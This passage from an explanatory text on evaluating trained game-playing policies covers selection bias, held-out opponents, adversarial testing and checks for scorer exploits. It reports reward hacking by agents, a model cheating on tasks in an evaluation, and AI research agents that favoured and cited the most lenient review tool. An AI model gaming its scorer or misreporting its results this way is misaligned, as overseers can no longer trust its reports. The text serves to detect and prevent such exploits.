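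Chrabaszcz and colleagues reserved one processor to test the current centre during training, and then tested the final centre on 30 games. These test scores did not affect the updates. If they had reported the centre with the best test score, that score would again have been biased upward. When 1,000 equally good centres each play two games, the best average exceeds their true mean score by about 2.3 times the standard deviation of a single game's score.

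Thirty games can measure one policy well, but they don't show what another training run would produce. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the three canonical ES runs of Chrabaszcz and colleagues averaged 21.0, 11.2 and −9.8. The 2017 form of ES scored 21.0 in all three runs. Comparing only the best runs would show a tie and hide how unreliable canonical ES was on this game. Three runs are also too few to estimate its average performance. Their mean is 7.5, but the usual 95% confidence interval extends 39 points either way, beyond both ends of the scale.

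Someone who only needs a good Pong player can reasonably keep the best policy from three training runs. The report should then give that policy's score on fresh games and mention the other two runs, since anyone who repeats the training may get a policy that loses.

### Averages that hide losses

Three Red policies in the flag game could each average five flags per match and still have very different records. Suppose Blue captures every flag Red does not. The first policy draws 5–5 every time. The second wins 6–4 in 80% of matches and loses 1–9 in the rest. The third wins 8–2 in 40% and loses 3–7 in the rest.

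| Policy | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always draws | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Usually wins narrowly | 5 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| Usually loses | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 60% |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of a few extreme results. But it also excludes every loss of the second policy. Designers who care about rare failures therefore also need the failure rate, using a definition of failure they fixed before the test. A plot of all the scores is better still, because it would show that the second and third policies never score five.

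The million-point Q*bert policy is an extreme case because its mean score was far from the score of any single game. It failed in 73% of its 30 test games, but with so few games its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. Even a policy with no failures in 30 games could have a true failure rate of up to 10%, at 95% confidence.

A policy's mean score in a multi-agent game depends partly on its opponents. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes one policy that scores very well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones, and another that does fairly well against everyone. Their mean scores can be almost the same. For a contest with changing opponents, Chen and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating system that accounts for opponents' strength, and each final entry played about 1,000 matches. Separate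 results for each opponent would show the difference between the two policies more directly.

### Opponents and partners kept out of training

New seeds change the starting positions but not the players, so a policy that depends on the habits of its training opponents will keep its high score. A held-out check needs opponents that the designers did not use to train or choose the policy. In the maritime competition of Li and colleagues, the fixed-pool system's win rate fell from 78% against its training opponents to 34% against new ones.

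Chen and colleagues ran their contest in Neural MMO, a game in which 16 teams of eight agents explore, gather resources and fight on a shared map. Entrants first played against built-in teams and then against each other. Some ranked high in the early rounds but lost their lead against other entrants, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Results against the strongest built-in teams were similar to those of the final tournament, so a strong enough fixed set of opponents can be a useful test that takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues also released 20 of the submitted policies for other researchers to test against. These no longer count as held-out opponents for a policy that has trained against them.

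For cooperative games, researchers can train several policies separately and pair each with partners from other runs. Hu and colleagues did this with 12 Hanabi agents and found that they coordinated badly. Twelve runs give 66 pairs, but the results are not independent because each policy appears in 11 of them. The policies may also share behaviors that come from the training method, so partners made by other methods, and human partners, are a harder test.

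### The Melting Pot contest

Melting Pot, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has the most developed set of held-out players. Developers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game whose rules and map they know. The evaluators then mix these agents with a background population that the developers have not seen. The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

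*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used four of these games. Evaluators tested the final entries of 23 teams in 51 held-out scenarios, generally for 80 episodes each. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. Twelve of the scenarios were not fresh, because teams had received scores on them during a practice phase and could adjust their agents in response.

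The winning team wrote its policies by hand, with separate rules for each game. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how the team's agents recognised each other. In a game about claiming territory, they fired a beam whenever they met a new player, and treated anyone who did not fire back as a stranger. Trivedi and colleagues also describe two focal agents that killed the only background agent and then shared its territory. In another game, players must clean a river for apples to grow. Focal agents started cleaning to prompt the background agents to join in, then left the cleaning to them and ate apples.

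This behaviour scored well because the ranking counted only the focal agents' returns. The organisers wanted to measure cooperation with strangers, but entries could rank highly without cooperating, even though the background agents were new to them. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low returns. They suggest measuring the background agents' returns as well and ranking entries separately in each game, since the top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others.

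A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports their concern. It used a statistical model to estimate how well each entry handled demands such as reciprocity and following conventions. The higher-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios without these demands, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and conventions. This suggests the leaders gained much of their advantage where cooperation did not matter. The evidence is limited because some demands appeared in few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly.

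The organisers' next contest tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in Concordia, a text-based simulator. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports significant gaps in those agents' abilities too.

### Training an adversary against the frozen policy

Held-out opponents play in their own way and do not look for a particular policy's weaknesses. Exploitability, the gain of the best possible opponent, would measure the worst case, but nobody can search every opponent in a large game. An approximate best-response test trains opponents to find weaknesses instead:

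1. Freeze the policy, now called the victim.
2. Train several adversaries against it, each from new random parameters and with its own return as the only score.
3. Pick the strongest adversary and measure its average return in fresh games, because the winner's curse applies to adversaries too.
4. Subtract the return that a player in the same role would get at equilibrium, and report the gain with the number of adversaries and the length of their training.

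In the flag game, Red might lose by an average of two flags to the best of 15 adversaries, each trained for 50 million steps. Apart from sampling error, the adversary's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, since the best possible opponent would gain at least as much.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested policies this way in Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Both players have the same role, so an adversary with a return above zero is beating the victim. They used PPO to train five victims by self-play for 25 million steps and three adversaries against each victim for up to 50 million steps. On average, the adversaries began beating their victims after fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the victims' training. The victims varied widely, and some were hard to beat.

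Czempin and Gleave also trained policies against populations of up to 80 opponents. With 80, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps to take the lead as they did in the self-play case. But training all 80 opponents as well as the policy took 81 times as much computation for each of the policy's training steps.

Which kind of victim looked more robust depended on how long the adversaries trained. After about 20 million steps, the average adversary of a self-play victim got worse, while the adversaries of population-trained victims kept improving and eventually beat them. Results from only the end of training would therefore make self-play look more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play victims was unstable. A real opponent could keep an earlier, stronger version of itself, so the later decline does not make those victims safer. Testers should save adversaries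 throughout training, re-score the best ones and report the whole curve.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. In Simple Push, where only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, adversaries at first did no better than ordinary self-play opponents. Czempin and Gleave then let the players exchange one of 50 possible messages at a time. The messages did not affect movement or rewards, but adversaries playing the defender now achieved almost twice the return of the self-play defender. Adversaries in the other role did only slightly better than the self-play opponents in that role, so testing a single role could have missed most of the weakness. The baseline was the return of the victim's self-play opponent because the equilibrium return was unknown. The test also used only one training method, and a failed attack would be more convincing if a different method, such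 as an ES, had also failed.

A policy that has been retrained to resist an adversary needs to be tested against new ones. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier work on simulated robots, in which adversaries needed only 3% of the victims' training time to learn to beat them. In a game where the adversary had to block the victim's way, some won by falling over and curling into a ball, which made the victim lose its balance. The researchers then trained the victim further against its adversary until it could withstand it, but a newly trained adversary beat the victim.

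An adversary can also win through a flaw in the scorer. If a Blue adversary beats a frozen Red policy by crashing Red's program, this does not show that Red plays badly, and further training may not help. Testers need to watch how the strongest adversaries win before treating their gains as a measure of how well the frozen policy plays.

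## Testing for exploits before a result is reported

Tests with fresh games and held-out players still use the same reward rules, game engine and match program, so testers have to examine those parts of the scorer too. This work is easiest to start before training, when nobody has a good result to defend.

### Working out a score ceiling

No team in the flag game can capture more than ten flags, so a report of 12 captures must be wrong. Designers can calculate this kind of maximum before training, in an hour or two and without running any matches. They can then have the match program raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

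Comparing the maximum score from intended play with the maximum the rules allow can reveal a loophole before any variant has played. Under the flawed pick-up rule, the first maximum is 10 points and the second is 200.

Many games have no known maximum score, but testers can set a warning at the previous record. In Q*bert, that record was about 24,000 points, so the warning would have flagged the policy that reached nearly a million. A policy can also beat a record by playing well, so a flagged score is only a reason to look more closely.

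Past scores can also supply a warning level. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) mark a score as suspicious if it lies more than three interquartile ranges above the third quartile. If the middle half of a team's scores runs from 3 to 5 flags, the warning level is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 flags. The rule fails if the quartiles come from games that already contain the exploit. Eight of the Q*bert policy's 30 test games, more than a quarter, ended near a million points, so the third quartile is also near a million and no game crosses the warning level. The quartiles should come from policies whose play someone has already examined.

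An exploit can also produce a score below the ceiling. For example, an engine error might raise Red's captures from five to seven, a score that a very good team could reach without the error.

### Reviewing the scorer before the search begins

Someone who knows the common exploits can check the scorer's code for them before training. The developers of AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs, used a language model for this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Before an experiment began, a critique agent scanned the set-up for patterns that had led to exploits in the past. The mathematicians could also test the evaluation function in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and look at pictures of what it had scored. A full search could take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so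 finding an error at this stage saved a lot of computing.

The critique agent identified common exploits before launch, but others still appeared regularly during the search. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". The study does not compare exploit rates with and without the critique agent, and it acknowledges that evidence that such tools work is limited. A list of known patterns also can't include exploits that nobody has seen before.

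The mathematicians also relied on short trial runs. They started a search, watched how it developed and restarted it with a modified set-up. Designers who use an ES can do the same. A trial run to find loopholes should use several perturbation sizes and raw scores, since converting scores to ranks can hide a huge payoff. The designers would then discard the resulting policies and keep only what they had learned about the scorer.

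### Crashes, timeouts and impossible moves

During a match, the match program can check each turn for events that the rules forbid. In the flag game, no player should move more than one square per turn, and the flags on the ground, in players' hands and in the bases should always add up to ten. In hide-and-seek, a check that every object was still inside the arena would have raised an alarm when the hiders pushed a ramp through the wall. Such checks need little computation, but somebody has to think of each one. Crashes and timeouts need alarms too. An alarm for impossible moves would have missed the distant move in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, which was legal, but a crash alarm would have exposed it. Neither alarm would have gone off for the million-point bug in Q*bert, because the game kept running and the player made ordinary moves.

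A win rate can depend heavily on how crashed matches are counted. Suppose Red plays 100 matches, 40 of them crash, and Red wins 24 of the other 60. Red's win rate is 64% if crashes count as wins, 24% if they count as losses, and 40% if the match program voids them.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a similar choice when it estimated the length of task that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. The model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was very wide (13 to 11,400 hours) because no data remained for several of the long tasks.

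Voiding matches can also inflate a policy's win rate. If a Red policy tends to cause crashes when it is behind, voiding removes matches it would probably have lost and keeps its wins. In the example, Red might have lost all 40 crashed matches had they continued, so its true win rate could be 24%. Testers should therefore report how many matches they voided, replay each one from the same starting position, and decide in advance what share of voided matches makes a result unusable.

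An ES needs a fitness for every variant, so a match voided during training leaves a variant without one. The program can replay the match and, if it crashes again, leave the variant and its mirrored partner out of the update. Giving the variant the lowest score in the batch instead would push the policy away from crashes, but also away from any good play that triggered them.

### A second scorer

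An error in the flag counter affects every match in the same way, so running more matches won't reveal it, but a second scoring program can. A colleague who has not read the original code could write one that uses the recorded positions to count the flags lying in each base at the end of a match. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. The work might take a few days, mostly to save the right records and agree on what counts as a capture.

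Two scorers can still share a mistake. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, studied language models whose training reward came from a grader that followed a written marking scheme. A panel of three leading models from different families then judged the answers. With a weak grader, the models' scores rose sharply in training, but the gains did not carry over to the panel's scores. The panel revealed mistakes in how the grader applied the scheme, but it could not reveal flaws in the scheme itself because it used the same one. Even strong graders that followed the scheme preferred answers that judges without it rated worse overall. A colleague who writes the second flag counter from a faulty description of the game will likewise reproduce the fault.

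### A learned copy of Doom

The clearest example of a second scorer at work with an evolution strategy comes from the shooting game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy inside a neural network's imitation of the game and then tested it in the real one. In the scenario they used, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task. The procedure had five steps:

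1. A random policy played 10,000 games of real Doom, and the researchers recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. Another network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far. It could then stand in for the game engine.
4. CMA-ES trained a small policy, the controller, to survive as long as possible in this learned game. The controller had 1,088 parameters.
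5. The finished controller played 100 games of real Doom.

In some games during early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all. In others, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in real Doom. The prediction network had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. The controller also received the network's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the internal state of a game engine.

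They then varied the temperature, which controls how random the learned game is. The table gives the average survival time and its standard deviation in both versions of the game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
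| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Anyone who chose a controller by its score in the learned game would have picked the one trained at temperature 0.10, which did no better in real Doom than random moves. Rejecting scores above the maximum of 2,100 would not have caught the problem, because this controller scored 2,086.

The prediction network gives several possible continuations with a probability for each, and the program draws one of them. This explains part of the effect of temperature. In the usual form of the adjustment, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster fires with probability p at a given step, the adjusted probability is

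p′ = p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

Suppose p is 5%. The monster then fires with probability 7.2% at τ = 1.15, 0.3% at τ = 0.5, and less than one in a trillion at τ = 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so that controller did not need to exploit anything. Nearly every variant survived to the end, which left CMA-ES with almost no score differences to select on, and the resulting controller played like an untrained policy.

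Randomness also disrupts the tricks a controller does learn. Suppose a trick for putting out fireballs works only if the learned game responds as expected 20 times in a row. If each response is 99% reliable, the trick works 82% of the time. If each is 80% reliable, it works about 1% of the time, and dodging becomes the better way to survive. A temperature above 1 also makes the learned fireballs less predictable than the real ones, so a controller that can cope with them finds real Doom easier. This fits the scores at a temperature of 1.15, where the controller survived longer in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was probably too hard to learn much from, and the score in the real game fell, although it varied less from game to game.

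### Watching recorded games

People who watch a policy play can notice a flaw that nobody thought to measure, as the StarCraft researchers did when their agents ran outside the controlled area. But watching takes time, and viewers can easily miss a rare exploit. If a policy uses an exploit in 5% of its matches, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen recordings will show it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 recordings, which for flag matches takes just over an hour and a half at two turns per second.

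The highest-scoring matches are more likely to contain an exploit, so testers should start with those. They should also check some ordinary matches, because an exploit that occurs in every match doesn't stand out among the highest-scoring ones. The AlphaEvolve mathematicians found pictures of a program's output more useful than its code, which could exceed 1,000 lines. In a team game, a map of where players spend their time or place flags can serve the same purpose.

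A viewer has to know what normal play looks like, and even then may not be able to find the flaw, as with the baiting cycle in Q*bert.

### Automatic detectors and rare exploits

A program can examine far more matches than a person can. Shihab and colleagues built six detectors and tested them on 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds, with policies from five gradient-based learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand and found exploits in 21.3% of them. The detectors' precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 78.4%. Their recall, the share of exploits that raised an alarm, was 81.7%. The best general-purpose anomaly detector in the comparison had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 67.1%. The revised version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (*Findings* of the ACL, 2026), reports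 the same main figures.

One detector compares the reward with a separate measure of the true objective and flags episodes where their ratio is unusual. Another flags episodes in which the two measures stop rising together. A third flags unusual sequences of three actions, such as picking up a flag, dropping it and picking it up again. The system added less than 5% to the computation, but Shihab and colleagues note that it requires a well-defined true objective. Designers who have one sometimes can't train on it directly because it is too slow or expensive to measure in millions of training matches, but measuring it in a few hundred test matches is practical.

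Precision depends on how common exploits are. The published figures imply that about 6.1% of episodes without exploits raised a false alarm. The table applies this false-alarm rate and the same recall to 10,000 episodes.

| Episodes with an exploit | Exploits found | Exploits missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,130 (21.3%) | 1,740 | 390 | 479 | 78% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 817 | 183 | 548 | 60% |
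| 100 (1%) | 82 | 18 | 603 | 12% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | 608 | 1% |

Shihab and colleagues could raise precision to about 85–90% with a stricter threshold that reduced recall to 65–70%. But if only 1% of episodes contained exploits, about four out of five alarms would still be false.

Detection looks more reliable when testers judge a whole policy instead of single episodes. If a policy exploits a flaw in a quarter of its matches, about 25 of 100 matches should raise an alarm, compared with about six for a policy that doesn't exploit flaws. That difference is too large to be chance if the false alarms are independent, but they may not be, because a policy with an unusual style could trigger the same false alarm in many matches. The experiments also didn't include policies trained with an ES, so the error rates for those policies could be different.

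### Changing details that should not matter

A skilled team should play about as well when the map is mirrored, the colours are changed or the players are renumbered, but an exploit may depend on one of these details. Testers can play each starting position in both the original and the changed version and compare the two scores. This doubles the number of matches but cancels much of the luck.

The score can fall after the change even without an exploit, because a policy that has always started on the left may never have learned to play from the right. To tell these causes apart, testers can mirror the map along with the policy's observations and moves. The policy then receives the same input as before, so any change in the average score must come from the scorer. If the score falls only when the observations stay unmirrored, the policy generalises badly.

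None of these checks would catch the pick-up exploit, because dropping and picking up a flag works equally well on either side of the map. The table shows, in hindsight, how unevenly the checks would have performed on some cases from games.

| Case | Score ceiling | Alarms | Second scorer | Changed details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, a million points | Yes, with the old record as a warning level | No | Yes, by counting completed levels | Yes, it failed from most starting positions |
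| Tic-tac-toe, distant move | No | Yes, for crashes | Yes, by counting lines of five | Yes, with more memory for the opponents |
| StarCraft II, regenerating shields | If the total exceeds the nominal maximum | No | Yes, by counting wins, unless the team also wins | Yes, with regeneration switched off |
| StarCraft II, return of control | No | Only with an alarm at the boundary | No, because the team really won | Perhaps, with the boundary moved |
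| Always rock, against ten fixed players | No | No | No | No |

Watching would probably have exposed the Q*bert, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft cases. The weak pool in rock-paper-scissors calls for different opponents.

### How a check loses its independence

If designers discard every policy that fails a check and retrain with a new random seed until one passes, passing is weak evidence that the final policy is free of exploits, because they would have kept training until some policy passed. For example, suppose every training run produces an exploit and the check misses 18.3% of exploits, as the detectors of Shihab and colleagues did. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten policies passes is 87%.

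A check loses its independence faster if it becomes part of the fitness. The designers of the flag game could set fitness to the lower of the two scorers' counts, so that an ES would gain nothing from an error in only one of them. This may well be worth doing, but the search would then move towards anything that raises both counts, including flaws the scorers share. Their agreement would no longer provide separate evidence, so the final test would need a third scorer. Selection on a check led Ofria's digital organisms to copy themselves slowly during the test and quickly afterwards.

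Researchers can also introduce selection when they choose settings. Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a controller in real Doom, but anyone who prefers temperature 1.15 because of its real score has used the real game to choose. The effect is probably modest here. With 100 games per setting, the average of 1,092 has a standard error of about 56 and is 224 higher than the next-best setting's average. Differences between training runs might explain more of that lead, but the published table doesn't show them. It does list all five settings, so readers can see the alternatives.

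Detectors also need independent tests. Shihab and colleagues labelled another 13,091 episodes, which had no expert labels, by agreement among at least three of the six detectors. Testing the detectors against those labels would have been circular, so they calculated precision and recall only from the experts' labels. However, they also used the expert-labelled episodes to set the detectors' thresholds, which may make the figures slightly too favourable.

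The practical remedy is for designers to keep one check out of all training and selection, and to run it once on the policy they intend to report. If that policy fails and they change something in response, they need a new final check for the next result.

### One suspicious result from start to finish

Suppose fitness in the flag game is the number of captured flags, and an ES produces a Red policy that averages 8.4 in 200 fresh matches against held-out Blue teams. The previous policy averaged 5.2. Unknown to the designers, the engine counts a flag twice if a player puts it down on the eastern edge of Red's base. The testers go through the checks in order of cost:

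1. **Ceiling.** Red never scores more than ten in a match, so the result passes. Nobody had calculated the ceiling for both teams together, which is also ten.
2. **Alarms.** One match crashes, and the testers void it. The others contain only legal moves, and there are always ten flags on the map.
3. **Second scorer.** A colleague's program counts the flags in each base at the end of the recordings. Red has four in about 80% of matches and five in the rest, an average of 4.2. Blue has all the others. According to the match program, Red won every match by 8–6 or 10–5. In fact it lost 4–6 or drew 5–5.
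4. **Recorded games.** The two programs disagree about every match, so a few recordings are enough. Red's players put each flag down on the edge of the base, and the displayed count rises by two.
5. **Changed details.** The testers mirror the map, the observations and the moves. Red plays exactly as before, but its flags now land on a western edge and its average falls to 4.2. The flaw is therefore in how the engine handles the eastern edge.

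The second scorer confirms that the previous policy captured 5.2 flags on average. The new policy has a higher score, plays worse and loses its lead when each flag is counted only once, so it meets all three conditions for an exploit. A ceiling on the combined score would have exposed the exploit immediately, since 8 + 6 is more than ten.

The designers fix the error by giving every flag its own number and counting each number once. They also add the combined ceiling to the match program, then rescore the old recordings, because other policies and published baselines may have gained points from the same error. A learned game needs a different repair. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose letting the trained controller play the real game, recording what happens, and training the prediction network on the new recordings. This adds data from the situations the controller actually reaches.

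The designers start again from random parameters, with a new opponent pool and several random seeds, and repeat all the checks. Continuing from the old Red parameters would take less compute, but those were selected for the wrong thing over several hundred rounds. Blue policies in the old opponent pool may also have adapted to a Red team that stopped at the edge of its base, and with CMA-ES the covariance matrix may still favour directions that led to the exploit. The second scorer has now influenced the design, so the designers ask another colleague for a final check that nobody has used yet.

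Suppose the averages from five new runs range from 5.1 to 6.0 captures. The published result should give all five averages, along with the withdrawn score of 8.4, the flaw behind it and the check that exposed it. It should also give the number of voided matches and the number of policies the designers rejected, and list the checks that influenced training or selection. Publishing the recordings and the code for both scorers lets other researchers look for flaws that the designers missed.

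### When an AI agent runs the study

AI agents that design experiments, run them and write the report can be selective about which checks they cite. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes a study in which agents had six days to investigate questions from unpublished papers and could submit their drafts to several automatic review tools. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The human reviewers, who had written the original papers, rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the conclusions lacked support.

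If an agent runs the flag experiment, someone else should choose the final check before training starts. They should also keep the agent from changing the scorer or deciding which matches to void. A separate program can recalculate every figure in the agent's report from the recorded matches.
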